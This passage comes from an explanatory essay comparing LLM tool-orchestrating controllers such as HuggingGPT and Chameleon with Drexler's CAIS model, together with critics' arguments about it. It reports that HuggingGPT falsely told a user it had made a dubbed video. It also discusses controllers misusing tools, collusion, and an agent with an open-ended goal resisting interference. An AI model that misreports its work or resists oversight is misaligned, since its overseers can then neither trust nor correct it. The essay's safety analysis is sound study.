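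Researchers were still developing the written-program approach in 2025. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) builds on VisProg, with DeepSeek-V3 writing the programs instead of GPT-3. The vision models are OWL-ViT and BLIP, both from 2022. VisProg was promoted as needing no training, but the newer system adds a training stage, which starts with programs that make one call to a vision model and progresses to programs that make four. *Once Upon an Input* (2025), which cites ViperGPT, is also about writing a separate program for each input.

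### A catalogue of millions

Wu and colleagues expected that a system with thousands of tools would need a filter to shorten the list first. Soon afterwards, some of the same researchers at Microsoft published *TaskMatrix.AI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a plan to connect a language model to millions of APIs. An API lets one program use another, so the catalogue would include office software, cloud services and household devices as well as AI models. The researchers described Visual ChatGPT as the first application of the idea.

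In the proposed system, the controller writes an outline of the solution in plain English, which the user can edit. A selector then searches the catalogue for APIs that fit the outline, the controller writes code that calls them, and an executor runs the code. If a step fails or no suitable API exists, the controller can revise the outline.

The most detailed demonstration uses PowerPoint. A presentation already contains a slide that lists five technology companies, and the user asks for a slide about each one, with its founder, location, mission, products and subsidiaries. ChatGPT writes five calls per company:

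1. Create a slide.
2. Select the title box.
3. Insert the company's name.
4. Select the content box.
5. Insert the text.

This comes to 25 calls, which the executor carries out with keyboard shortcuts. None of the calls retrieves information, so the facts on the slides come from ChatGPT's training.

The order of these calls depended on the documentation. For each selecting function, Liang and colleagues had included a sentence telling ChatGPT to select the box before inserting text. Without this guidance, ChatGPT sometimes got the order right, but at other times it inserted the company's name before selecting the title box. The researchers then showed ChatGPT the wrong calls next to the correct ones and asked what lessons it could draw. Two of its five answers were general enough to add to the documentation. This suggests that people can improve a controller fairly easily by correcting the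 documentation, without changing the model.

The PowerPoint demonstration does not test the claim about millions of APIs. It needed only a few functions, so Liang and colleagues left out the selector, but finding the right function among millions is the hard part of the proposal. *TaskMatrix.AI* is a position paper and reports no success rates.

### A mixed set of tools

In *Chameleon*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2023) used a smaller catalogue of 13 tools and measured what it added. Two are expert models: an image captioner and a text detector that reads the words in a picture. Seven use an OpenAI language model with different prompts for jobs such as recalling background knowledge or writing Python. The other four are a web search, two tools that check and run the Python, and a set of rules that extracts the final answer.

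The controller's plan is only a list of names. For a question about which kind of persuasion an advertisement uses, the list is:

```
[Text_Detector, Knowledge_Retrieval,
 Solution_Generator, Answer_Generator]
```

The tools run in that order and share a store of information. The text detector adds the words in the advertisement, and the language model adds background on types of persuasion. The solution generator, another prompt to the language model, works out an answer from everything in the store. The final tool matches that answer to one of the options. The plan doesn't need placeholders like HuggingGPT's because every tool can read what the earlier ones stored.

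Lu and colleagues limited the controller's choices with rules. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, a plan had to end with the last two tools in the example above. If it didn't, the program discarded the plan and ran only those two. On TabMWP, a set of math problems about tables, the tool that writes Python had to come before the ones that check and run it. The controller could not revise a plan once the tools had started.

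| System | ScienceQA | TabMWP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reasoning in words | 83.99% | 90.81% |
| GPT-4, writing Python | not reported | 96.93% |
| Chameleon with GPT-4 | 86.54% | 98.78% |
| Best fine-tuned model listed | 91.68% | 58.52% |
| People | 88.40% | 90.22% |

The paper's abstract gives larger gains than this table, 11.37 points on ScienceQA and 17.0 on TabMWP, because it compares Chameleon with earlier systems built on older language models. On ScienceQA, GPT-4 without tools accounts for 8.82 of the 11.37 points, and the tools added the other 2.55. On TabMWP, the tools added 1.85 points to the score GPT-4 achieved by writing Python, eliminating about 60 percent of the remaining errors.

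The tools helped most when the question depended on something GPT-4 couldn't read. On ScienceQA questions with an image, Chameleon scored 77.64 percent and GPT-4 alone scored 71.49. On questions with no accompanying text or image, Chameleon scored slightly lower than GPT-4, with 92.13 percent against 92.89.

Lu and colleagues also switched off tools one at a time, with ChatGPT as the language model. The ScienceQA score fell by 8.4 points without the text detector and by 7.4 without the web search. These drops can't apply to all the questions, because ChatGPT used the web search on only 3 percent of them. They presumably cover only the questions where the plan included the tool, so they show that the tools mattered when ChatGPT used them, but not how much they mattered overall.

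GPT-4 wrote only 11 different plans for ScienceQA and 19 for TabMWP. An engineer could easily write 11 plans by hand, so on these tests the controller was mainly useful for choosing which plan suited each question. Choosing a plan is much easier than inventing a new combination of models for an unfamiliar request, so high scores on these tests are weak evidence that a controller could invent one.

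### Who fixes the parts and the order

In all of these designs, people supply the components that the language model can call. The model has more control over the order in which it calls them, and the designs differ most in whether it can change its plan.

| System | Who fixes the list of parts | Who fixes the order | Can the plan change midway? | What a person can read afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
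| HuggingGPT | Engineers fix the task types, and the controller chooses many of the models | Controller, in advance | No | The plan, the chosen models and their results |
| Visual ChatGPT | Engineers | Controller, one call at a time | Yes, after any result | The calls, their results and the file names |
| VisProg | Engineers | Controller, in advance | No | The program, with each line's input and output |
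| ViperGPT | Engineers | Controller, in advance | Only at conditions already in the program | The Python program and its stored values |
| TaskMatrix.AI (proposed) | API developers, with a selector to shorten the list | Controller, with edits by the user | Yes | The outline, the code and the results |
| Chameleon | Engineers | Controller, within fixed rules | No | The list of tools and what each one added |

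## The case that this is the composition Drexler described

Shen and colleagues built HuggingGPT four years after Drexler's report and do not cite it, so any resemblance is probably not deliberate. The case for a match rests mainly on two short sections near the end of the report. Section 38 gives reasons to expect that broad systems will consist of narrower ones, and section 39 describes how such a system could find the right part for each task.

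### Why broad systems have narrower parts

Drexler begins with human organisations. A chemical company needs people who know organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations. These specialists can train in parallel, because a chemist needs to know very little about finance, and they can work separately for most of the day. Someone has to coordinate them, but the coordinator needs only a little of the specialists' knowledge.

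On Drexler's account, coordinating specialists is a separate skill from doing their work, so a controller can coordinate well even if it is bad at the tasks it assigns. HuggingGPT's controller, for example, could schedule a pose detector and an image generator although it could not interpret or generate images itself.

Drexler also argues that a single large network would still divide the labour. If a job has distinct parts, a network that does the whole job has to reproduce them internally, where engineers can less easily see how they fit together.

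Drexler's example from machine learning is a translation system that Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017. One component acted as a manager, choosing several small networks from a pool of thousands to process each fragment of a sentence. During training, the small networks came to specialise in different kinds of grammar and meaning, though nobody had assigned them these specialities. Drexler credits the design with a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity.

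The example supports only part of the argument. These small networks were the "experts" of a mixture-of-experts model. They had the same design and were trained together, so the example shows only that a trained manager can divide work among networks trained alongside it. A controller that uses a model hub has to divide work among models that other people trained for their own purposes.

### Tasks and services in one space

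Section 39 is about combining separate models. When Drexler wrote it, a network that recognised faces was different from one that classified photographs, and neither could play Go or translate French. He doubted that any single design would be best for all of these jobs, so he asked how a system could combine many narrow networks and still seem seamless to its user. His proposal treats the choice of a network as a search for near neighbours:

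1. Give each service a vector, which is a list of numbers that marks a position in a space.
2. Give each task a vector in the same space, so that a task lies close to the services that can do it.
3. When a request arrives, measure how close its vector is to the vector of each service.
4. Run the nearest service, or try several of the nearest.
5. If no service is close enough, pass the request to a service that develops new services.

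Vectors like these are called embeddings, and neural networks learn them from data. By 2019 researchers had placed different kinds of things in a shared space, such as food photographs and recipes, or shoppers and products. Drexler suggested training the vectors for tasks and services together. These vectors would encode the kind of task, the subject matter (he mentions urban, desert and Martian scenes), the form of the output, and limits on the model's size or speed.

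The most common measure of closeness in neural networks is cosine similarity, which is calculated by scaling two vectors to length 1, multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Here is a made-up example with three services. The first number in each vector stands for images, the second for sound and the third for sentences. (Real embeddings have tens to thousands of numbers, and their meanings are rarely this tidy.)

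- Image captioner: (0.6, 0, 0.8)
- Object detector: (1, 0, 0)
- Speech transcriber: (0, 0.6, 0.8)

A user asks what is going on in a photograph, and the request gets the vector (0.8, 0, 0.6). All four vectors already have length 1, so the captioner's score is:

```
(0.8 × 0.6) + (0 × 0) + (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.96
```

The same calculation gives the other scores:

| Request | Captioner | Detector | Transcriber |
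|---|---|---|---|
| What is going on in this photograph? (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| How many people are in this photograph? (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Write a piano tune. (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

The first request goes to the captioner and the second to the detector.

The system can't always run the nearest service. For the third request, the piano tune, the transcriber has the highest score but can't write music. The system needs a cut-off, say 0.75, and if every service scores below it, the system has to treat the request as one that no service covers. A cut-off is easier to set in a space with many dimensions, because two vectors pointing in random directions there almost always have a similarity close to 0.

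Searching such a space is fast. Drexler cites a 2017 algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on one processor, and Alibaba used it to recommend products at a scale of billions of items and customers. Searching the three million models on Hugging Face would be a much smaller task.

Getting good vectors is harder. Drexler proposes recording how well services perform on various tasks, then training the vectors until closeness predicts performance. He offers this as a direction for experiments and reports no test of it. Anyone trying it would first have to collect many performance results.

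### Tiles and gaps

Drexler uses the word "tile" for the region of tasks that a service covers. Broader services have larger tiles, so a captioner's is small. The gaps between tiles are tasks for which nobody has developed a service yet.

He describes two layers of services for filling the gaps. The first consists of systems that can learn a new task on demand. Each is like a very large tile that is slow to use, because the first request of a new kind needs training data and computing time. For the piano tune, such a system might further train an existing sound-generating model on piano music.

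If that fails, the request goes to the second layer, made up of systems that do AI research, which could search for a new network design, a new training method or better data. This costs more and takes longer, but it covers more kinds of task. Drexler expects these systems to hand out subtasks to narrower services too. Once they have produced a model that writes piano tunes, it becomes an ordinary tile, and the next user gets a tune without the wait.

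These layers make the collection general. Without them, even a huge collection of services could do only what its members can already do. In a 2018 talk, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in CAIS serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

Drexler makes two claims about task space. The weaker claim is that tiles and gaps are a useful way to think about broad AI systems. The stronger one is that engineers could build such a system with vectors. He writes that the weaker claim would hold even if another technique worked better, so a system that picks its services by reading English could still fit his description.

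### Matching while the system runs

Section 39.2 of Drexler's CAIS report applies its picture of task space to both static and dynamic matching. His description therefore seems to cover a language model that connects narrow systems itself, as well as systems that engineers connect in advance.

An engineer building a program that describes photographs could search the space once, find the captioner and write it into the code, while an assistant that receives all sorts of requests would search again for each one. Drexler adds that the picture applies equally to services that developed within one system and to services that different people developed independently, as on a model hub. A controller that chooses among other people's models at run time was therefore already part of CAIS in 2019.

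Planning is a weaker point in the case. A search for near neighbours finds a service for a task, but it doesn't split a request into tasks. The request for the picture of the girl, for example, isn't close to any single service, so something first has to split it into two tasks. Drexler leaves this to high-level services, which he expects to operate by "delegating tasks and coordinating other, narrower services", but section 39 doesn't explain how they would decide what to delegate. HuggingGPT used an ordinary chat model with a long prompt to plan the tasks, which worked, but not reliably.

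### HuggingGPT and the 2019 picture compared

HuggingGPT matches tasks to models at run time, and two of the paper's demonstrations show it making the kind of choice Drexler had in mind. In one, a user asks the system to "read" an image that contains an invoice number. The controller plans an image-to-text task, a type that includes both captioning models and models that read printed text. It chooses TrOCR, one of the latter, and its stated reason is that this model's training suits the task. In the other, a user wants to complete a sentence about how COVID-19 spreads, and the system uses BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical literature.

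In Drexler's terms, the first choice depends on the form of the output and the second on the subject matter. Shen and colleagues selected these demonstrations themselves, so they show that the controller could make such choices but not how often it did.

Both designs also allow new parts to be added without changing the others. Drexler's version needs a vector for each new service, and HuggingGPT needs a description. Descriptions are practical because developers already write them, but they contain whatever the developer chose to write, while a vector trained on test results would reflect what the model can do.

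HuggingGPT matches tasks to models differently. The program first narrows the choice by task type and number of downloads, and the controller then reads the descriptions of the models that remain. In the example with three services, this would be like dividing the space into regions and searching only the most popular services in one of them.

Some of this is compatible with section 39. Drexler allows for separate spaces for different classes of task, and for selection criteria other than distance. But a ranking by downloads is the same for every request of a given type, so it doesn't help identify which model suits a particular request. HuggingGPT also doesn't learn from its results, so a model that has failed at a task a hundred times is just as likely to reach the shortlist the next time.

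The largest difference is that no part of HuggingGPT can add a new type of task or train a model. Its controller has to choose from 24 types. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a user asks for a dubbed video of an astronaut walking in space. The controller plans two tasks, one to make the video and one to turn the title into speech. None of the 24 types covers joining a soundtrack to a video, so the system produces a video file and a separate audio file. The user is nevertheless told that the system combined them into a dubbed video.

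In Drexler's scheme, that request would have gone to a service that could develop the missing tool. An engineer could have written it in a few minutes, since ordinary software routinely joins sound to video. HuggingGPT had no way to request the tool, and its controller did not report that it was missing.

HuggingGPT therefore fits the parts of CAIS that concern coordinating services and choosing them at run time. It isn't comprehensive in Drexler's sense, and it cannot become so unless people extend it.

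### What engineers decided and what the controller decided

HuggingGPT's controller took over much of an engineer's work, but the system's engineers still made many decisions before the first request arrived.

| Part of the process | Engineers decided | The controller decided |
|---|---|---|
| Overall design | The four stages, and the prompts with their worked examples | Nothing |
| Task planning | The 24 task types and the format of a plan | Which tasks to run, in what order and on which inputs |
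| Model selection | The filter by task type, the ranking by downloads and the length of the shortlist | Which model on the shortlist to use |
| Task execution | How results pass from one task to the next, and what happens after an error | Nothing |
| Response generation | What information the controller receives, and instructions for the reply | The wording of the reply |

The engineers made the decisions in their column once, for all requests, while the controller made its decisions again for each request. In Drexler's terms, the design of the stages is static and the plan is dynamic. He expected such a mixture, so the engineers' part in HuggingGPT doesn't count against the comparison.

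The table describes the system in the paper, but the published program fixes the choice of some models and can also change the controller's plan. For example, it has a rule for a mistake that the engineers evidently expected often enough to handle in code. If the plan includes drawing a picture from an outline but leaves out the description of the picture, the program extracts an outline from the image instead.

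Developers on Hugging Face also influenced the result by training the expert models and writing the descriptions. So did everyone who downloaded a model, mostly without knowing it, because downloads affected which models reached the shortlist. Many independent people made these decisions, which is close to Drexler's picture of services that different groups develop and improve separately.

The controller's column lists the decisions that depend on what the user wants. An engineer can't make these in advance without guessing what users will request. They are also the decisions that section 39 explains least.

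### Drexler's own review in 2023

In 2023 Drexler went back through the report and compared it with what had happened since. He thought that its abstract model of AI fitted the facts quite well, but that language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. (OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early language model, a month after the report came out.)

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, a single general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* also criticises his report, mainly for neglecting foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses.

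Drexler's report had argued that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. He conceded that language models weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively, because they showed how one system could have very broad abilities. He also thought that general agents might be easier to reach than he had previously believed.

But he held that a general model can still fill a narrow role. Developers specialise language models by fine-tuning or prompting them, which can make them cheaper and more reliable for a particular job. On this view, a service is defined by its task, however general the technology that provides it. This makes it easier to count HuggingGPT's controller as a service. It also makes CAIS harder to refute, because almost any use of a general model for a particular task would then count as a service.

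By 2023, Drexler thought that section 38 had held up, since developers were combining language models with tools and with other kinds of model. He wrote that section 39 describes a relatively flat and changeable organisation of services, but he now preferred a model in which patterns of delegation are flexible but fairly stable, because it was closer than task space to what developers were building.

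He also expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models. This describes a controller well, but it was hardly a prediction, because the review cites papers from June 2023, and HuggingGPT and Visual ChatGPT had appeared by then. It is better evidence of how Drexler would classify such systems. He called them services and expected them to develop into something that works like a general agent but has a different internal structure.

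### Later essays, to 2026

Drexler has continued the argument in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, where the essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025) comes closest to discussing controllers. He argues that two difficulties had held specialised models back. Training a specialist model requires subject experts, who rarely know machine learning. Coordinating specialists requires engineering, because something has to choose among them, pass information between them and manage the order of work.

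Drexler thinks AI is lowering both costs. On coordination he writes, "What required special engineering skills becomes an AI task", which is almost exactly the change from a fixed pipeline to HuggingGPT. Large general models remain in his account as one kind of specialist among many, used to understand requests and direct other models. A controller's ability to specify tasks matters more than its ability to do them, just as the manager of a chemical plant doesn't need to be its best chemist.

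The essay adds an argument from cost. The computation needed to train a model grows with its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) multiplied by the amount of training text. The best amount of text grows along with the number of parameters, so the cost rises roughly with the square of the model's size. A model one tenth as large costs about one hundredth as much to train:

| Models for the same training budget | Parameters in each | Parameters in total |
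|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 billion | 500 billion |
| 100 | 50 billion | 5 trillion |
| 10,000 | 5 billion | 50 trillion |

Drexler concludes that the smaller models could together hold 10 to 100 times as much information. This is probably too high, since each model would need to learn grammar and basic facts before it learned anything specialized, so the models would store much of the same material. The figures also leave out the work of finding experts and preparing the data, as Drexler acknowledges.

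Drexler's best example is Biomni, a research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. An AI agent helped to assemble them, which is an advance on HuggingGPT's fixed list. He also cites NovelSeek, a system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that develops training methods and network designs for particular scientific tasks. NovelSeek is much closer than HuggingGPT to the gap-filling services of section 39. Drexler suggests that systems like NovelSeek could extend systems like Biomni, but he does not report that anyone has connected the two.

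In the essay, Drexler expects models to eventually pass vectors to one another instead of text. These vectors would carry the content of the work, whereas in 2019 he proposed vectors mainly for finding the right service. Passing vectors could help with a weakness of the 2023 systems, whose controllers received an image as a file name or a one-line caption.

The essay is less reliable on how widely companies use controllers. Drexler writes that major companies have already put such systems into production. The supporting details are in a footnote that a language model wrote from another AI system's research report, and the essay warns readers not to cite them as facts. Drexler's claim is plausible, but this footnote adds little support.

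In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a summary of the series from around the start of 2026, Drexler says that systems with several components have become dominant and that coordinating them has become central. He supports the first claim by quoting a February 2024 article from Berkeley AI Research, which made the weaker claim that such systems were increasingly producing the best results.

The same essay also describes an arrangement for large and important projects, and HuggingGPT fits it less well than it fits the 2019 report. In this arrangement, several AI systems propose competing plans and others criticise them. People choose a plan with advice from AI, specialised systems carry out its parts, and the results lead to revisions. In HuggingGPT, a single language model writes the only plan, and the user sees it only after the system has carried it out. TaskMatrix.AI is somewhat closer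 to what Drexler now recommends, because its proposed design lets a user edit the outline before any code runs.

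## The case that one general model does the essential work

HuggingGPT resolved only about a quarter as many requests when Vicuna-13b replaced GPT-3.5 as its controller, which suggests that much of the system's ability depends on the language model. The expert models are still necessary, since neither language model could have drawn a girl reading a book without an image generator.

Drexler's critics have mostly been concerned with AI far more capable than HuggingGPT, and some of their arguments predate it. They doubt that a collection of narrow services can match a single general system, and suspect that any collection that did match it would include a general system.

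### Soares's dilemma

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, expressed both doubts in one sentence of *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022), which briefly answers a series of proposals for making advanced AI safe. To present Drexler's proposal, he invented a speaker, "Imaginary Eric", who recommends splitting AI into separate services. Each service would help with a fragment of some large problem and have no goals of its own about the future. Soares warned that his imaginary speakers might misrepresent the real people.

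He answers that either the separate services "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and are too weak to matter, or one of them has enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem (getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend).

Soares expects a particular version of that problem, a "sharp left turn" in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains while the training that kept it on its intended goals fails to carry over. He compares this to human evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced a species that invented birth control. If one service in a collection went through such a change, the label "service" would make no difference.

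Soares states the dilemma but doesn't argue for either half. Richard Ngo gives arguments for both in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which he wrote after several conversations with Drexler.

### Tasks that don't divide

Ngo accepts that AI services may replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. But he thinks many complex tasks don't split into separable parts, such as writing the essay in which he makes this argument. For most of the time, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations, reading and general knowledge, and which changed as he wrote. It's hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

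Ngo objects to modules whose jobs people have to specify, or at least understand, rather than to modules in general. He expects such systems to lose to ones that learn their own internal structure, because people don't know what the best structure is. He points out that if any useful part counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one. He adds that people reuse the same mental abilities for most tasks, so services that need similar abilities would be more efficient as one system.

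HuggingGPT's results don't refute his argument. Shen and colleagues wrote their 130 test requests by starting from lists of task types, so the requests were already divisible into separate tasks. Each step only had to pass the next one something like a stick figure or a caption, which could not convey an impression of someone's ideas.

In HuggingGPT, the controller can handle work that can't be divided, such as writing an essay. This avoids the first half of Soares's dilemma but runs into the second, because the system then relies on one broadly capable part.

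### When the capable part is the controller

When someone put Soares's dilemma to the supporters of a related design, Drexler replied that the objection confused the services model with his separate argument about collusion, and that the collusion argument places no limit on how intelligent the systems are. The services model places no such limit either, since his 2019 report describes services that eventually perform at superhuman levels.

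Drexler's argument about collusion concerns question-answering systems. Some compete to propose solutions, and others compete to find faults in those solutions. The systems differ in knowledge, abilities and roles, and the critics keep no memory of earlier rounds. He argues that under these conditions an agreement to deceive people would be fragile, however intelligent the systems were.

This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that a service must be unintelligent, but it is a much weaker answer for a system with one controller. HuggingGPT has no rival planner or critic, so its controller could misuse the expert models without colluding with anything. The pose detector, for example, returns a stick figure whatever the plan is for. If engineers replaced GPT-3.5 with a far more capable model, the system would have no more checks on its controller than before. Drexler's more recent proposal,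 with competing plans and separate critics, would meet the objection better.

Ngo described this case in 2019, four years before HuggingGPT. He imagined an "overseer" service that combines other services to perform new tasks. It would need a broad understanding of the world, and would probably need to run for long stretches to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. They would then disagree about whether a divided overseer could compete with an undivided one.

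HuggingGPT uses the same language model for planning, model selection and the reply to the user, so a bad tendency in that model could affect all three. The controller is divided in the sense that each step has its own prompt, and the three could count as separate bounded services.

A researcher defending a related design, called an open agency architecture, instead accepted that one part would have general intelligence and proposed checking its work against a formal specification, a mathematically exact statement of what the result must satisfy. He agreed that this avoids the central problem, and called it a compromise for a world that may not have time to solve it. Formal checking suits engineering designs better than most of what people ask a controller for, such as a picture of a girl reading a book, which has no formal specification.

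Soares also expects that, even if every service were safe, undivided systems would improve so quickly that they would cause a catastrophe before people with narrow services could prevent one. Drexler doesn't dismiss this, and wrote in his 2023 review that dangerous agents could emerge with relative ease, perhaps unavoidably. One commenter on the review argued that a single agent would also be faster in a conflict, since it keeps all the information in one place and doesn't have to pass it around. Another replied that engineers who work with weapons insist on testing what they deploy, which favours systems with fixed parts. Controllers like HuggingGPT offer little evidence on either point, except that passing work around does take time.

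### Specialists adapted from one general model

Matthew Barnett's objection is economic. His *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) describes how he had understood the 2019 report. In that picture, developers train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, using as little computation as the task allows. Automation then spreads gradually from the tasks that are cheapest to automate to the most expensive.

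Barnett thinks foundation models make that picture wasteful. Once good performance on a set of tasks takes an enormous training run, it makes more sense to pay for one general model and adapt it cheaply to each task. He illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose that automating a task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it costs $1 billion per task. The totals are:

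| Tasks automated | A new model for each | One general model, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

The result depends on how much the tasks have in common. If the general model cost $100 billion and each adaptation cost $900 billion, 100 tasks would cost $90.1 trillion, and there would be little reason to share a general model. The shared part is clearly large, at least for language tasks. This also weakens Drexler's later case for spending a training budget on many small models.

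Drexler answered in his 2023 review that a general model can still fill focused roles. He also holds that broad knowledge doesn't imply broad aims. For example, a translation system may need some knowledge of almost every subject, but it only translates. One commenter on Barnett's essay suspected that readers were confusing two meanings of "narrow AI", a system with narrow goals and a system with narrow knowledge. Barnett replied that his point had been about the cost of training and that he hadn't interpreted Drexler as predicting narrow knowledge.

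Chameleon fits both Drexler's and Barnett's descriptions, since seven of its 13 tools were one OpenAI language model with different prompts. Those tools are seven services in Drexler's terms and one general model adapted seven times in Barnett's.

The choice of description matters more when something goes wrong. Barnett notes that if most AI systems descend from a few general models, a fault in one of those models can pass to everything built on it. Another commenter connected this with the engineering rule that backups help only when they don't all fail together. If a checker misses 10 percent of errors, adding an independent checker with the same miss rate would leave only 1 percent undetected. Adding a copy of the first checker could leave the full 10 percent, because the copy may miss the same errors. A controller that has the same model check its answer under a new prompt is closer to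 the second case, though the new prompt can still catch some mistakes.

Barnett does allow for specialist models, because a general model costs more to run and developers therefore have a reason to shrink it once they have adapted it to one job. He expects the amount of specialisation to vary with the work. A translation model could be small, while a system that does a chief executive's job might need to be as general as possible. A controller has to interpret any request, so it is probably closer to the second case.

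He also thought that high training costs would leave only a few firms making the leading general models. A commenter objected that Drexler had never predicted otherwise, and recalled him saying that the whole collection of services might fit on one floor of DeepMind's building. Barnett agreed that CAIS allowed for this, and called his essay an update to the model rather than a refutation. Barnett's *Distinguishing ways AI can be concentrated* (2024) distinguishes between developing models, supplying services, and controlling how people use them. He saw clear signs of concentration in development and moderately strong evidence of it in supply, but thought control was more widely spread, because users decide what to ask for. HuggingGPT was similarly mixed, since its controller came from one company, its expert models from many developers, and its requests from users.

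### Many copies of a few models

Barnett's essay gave Drexler credit for predicting millions of AIs rather than one huge system acting as a unit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, disputed this in the comments. He wrote that there were millions of copies of GPT-4, but that nobody had ever doubted AI systems could be copied. In stories about a single AI taking over, the AI usually consists of many copies that cooperate well enough to count as one agent.

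According to Kokotajlo, the copies had the same values, apart from any differences that came from their prompts, and the same memories, because an upgrade reached all of them. He saw no source of factions or power struggles among them. Drexler had described a modular world in which people put services together like products in an economy. Kokotajlo thought the field could have gone that way but had instead produced three big laboratories with three big models.

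Barnett agreed that identical copies counted against Drexler's model, and said his essay was partly about that. But he denied that the copies behaved as a unit. He argued that GPT-4 didn't plot with other copies of itself or pursue long-term aims, and that its values could change with the prompt. He called it a bounded service of the kind Drexler had described. He also pointed out that a human assistant can be highly general and still work in an economy with a detailed division of labour.

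Barnett and Kokotajlo disagreed partly because they used "unified" differently. Barnett meant something like the coordination among neurons in a brain, while Kokotajlo meant having shared values and memories without internal divisions. GPT-4 in 2023 was unified only in Kokotajlo's sense. Their substantive disagreement was about what would happen once such models acted more independently. Kokotajlo expected the danger to come from larger language models that could keep learning and ran in programs like AutoGPT, and he thought their goals would come increasingly from training rather than the prompt. Barnett thought it was too early to say, because nobody had yet watched large groups of copies try to coordinate.

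Kokotajlo said he would change his mind if different companies owned millions of different fine-tuned versions of the largest models, which would be somewhat similar to Drexler's forecast. He saw this happening already with smaller models such as Llama and Falcon, but not with the largest. By that standard, the three million models on Hugging Face aren't enough evidence for Drexler's forecast, because the variety has to be among the most capable systems. In a later interview, he still expected very little variety among those systems, and imagined a future in which about ten AI minds, each with a great many copies, decide almost everything.

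In a system like HuggingGPT, Kokotajlo's point applies much more to the controller than to the expert models. A pose detector and a speech model come from different developers and fail in different ways, but the controllers serving a thousand users at once are copies of one language model. The copies don't communicate, so they aren't acting together, but if the model tends to misread a certain phrase, it is likely to do so for all of the users.

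### Two meanings of "agent"

Seth Herd has spent about 20 years studying how the brain makes decisions. In 2023, he compared a language model on its own to a person who processes language superbly but has no goals, senses, memory of events or executive function (the ability to direct one's own thinking). He argued that recent programs had added all four, citing AutoGPT, BabyAGI, HuggingGPT and Reflexion, which lets a language model learn from its failed attempts.

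Herd called the results "language model cognitive architectures". The name comes from older computer models of the human mind, in which a central component repeatedly selects the next mental action. In his account, the language model plays that central role, and the tools around it serve as senses, memory and means of action. On this view, HuggingGPT looks more like one mind with added abilities than a collection of services.

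Shen and colleagues also call HuggingGPT an autonomous agent. If they and Herd are right, that seems to count against Drexler, who proposed services as an alternative to one agent in charge, though "agent" can mean two things here.

In the weaker sense, an agent receives a goal and works out the steps to reach it. HuggingGPT does this, since a user who wants the picture of the girl doesn't have to name any models. Herd himself describes its agency only as the pursuit of a limited range of goals that users define. AutoGPT goes further by setting its own subgoals as it works. Herd noticed that it sometimes stays stuck on one.

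In the stronger sense, an agent has goals that last from one request to the next and acts on them without being asked. HuggingGPT doesn't do this. Its prompt includes the earlier conversation, so a user can refer back to a previous picture, but after replying the program does nothing until another message arrives. Soares's and Ngo's warnings are mainly about agents of the stronger kind, and so is Drexler's objection to "unitary agency". Drexler doesn't object to the weaker kind, because CAIS includes agents that perform bounded tasks.

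The distinction holds only while requests take a short time to complete. Ngo describes a company that removes people from its decisions one at a time because the AI systems no longer benefit from their help. Eventually the combined system has a single instruction, to "maximise shareholder value". That is formally one request from a user, but it has no end, so a system pursuing it would hold the same goal for years and have reason to resist anything that got in the way. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

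Another commenter on Barnett's essay asked who decides which tasks AI should do: the AI itself, the company that made it, or all the people and businesses that use it. The commenter saw no difference between CAIS and an ordinary all-powerful agent if the AI surveys the world and chooses its own tasks. HuggingGPT's users choose the tasks, and each task usually ends within minutes. A system with the same four stages could be much more of an agent if its engineers let it run for months on one broad instruction.

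### Three questions of fact

No test of existing controllers can show whether a sharp left turn will happen. But the two sides also differ over matters that researchers can measure:

- **How well does a language model plan the tasks and choose the models?** If it does so poorly, engineers still have to do most of the arranging. If it does so well, Drexler's dynamic matching works in practice, but more of the system's intelligence is then in one part, as Soares predicted.
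- **Do separate expert models still add anything?** Barnett's argument suggests that a general model, or a cheap adaptation of one, will take over most of their work. Drexler expects specialists to remain worth calling because they are better or cheaper at their own tasks.
- **Can people inspect the whole system and keep it within bounds?** Drexler's case for safety depends on visible steps, limited tasks and independent checks. If the important decisions happen inside the controller, where nobody can read them, dividing the rest of the work among services offers much less protection.

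## How well language models plan and choose, prompted and trained

In HuggingGPT's own tests, GPT-3.5 named the right task for only about half of the simplest requests. GPT-4 had written the plans that counted as correct. Later in 2023, the same group built a better test, *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), by choosing the plans first and then having GPT-4 write requests to fit them.

### Naming tools and linking them

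TaskBench starts from a tool graph, in which an arrow runs from one tool to another that could use its result. For example, an arrow runs from a captioner to a speech model because the captioner produces text and the speech model accepts it. No arrow runs the other way, because the captioner accepts only images. The graph for Hugging Face's task types has 23 tools and 225 of the 506 possible arrows.

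Making a test item takes four steps:

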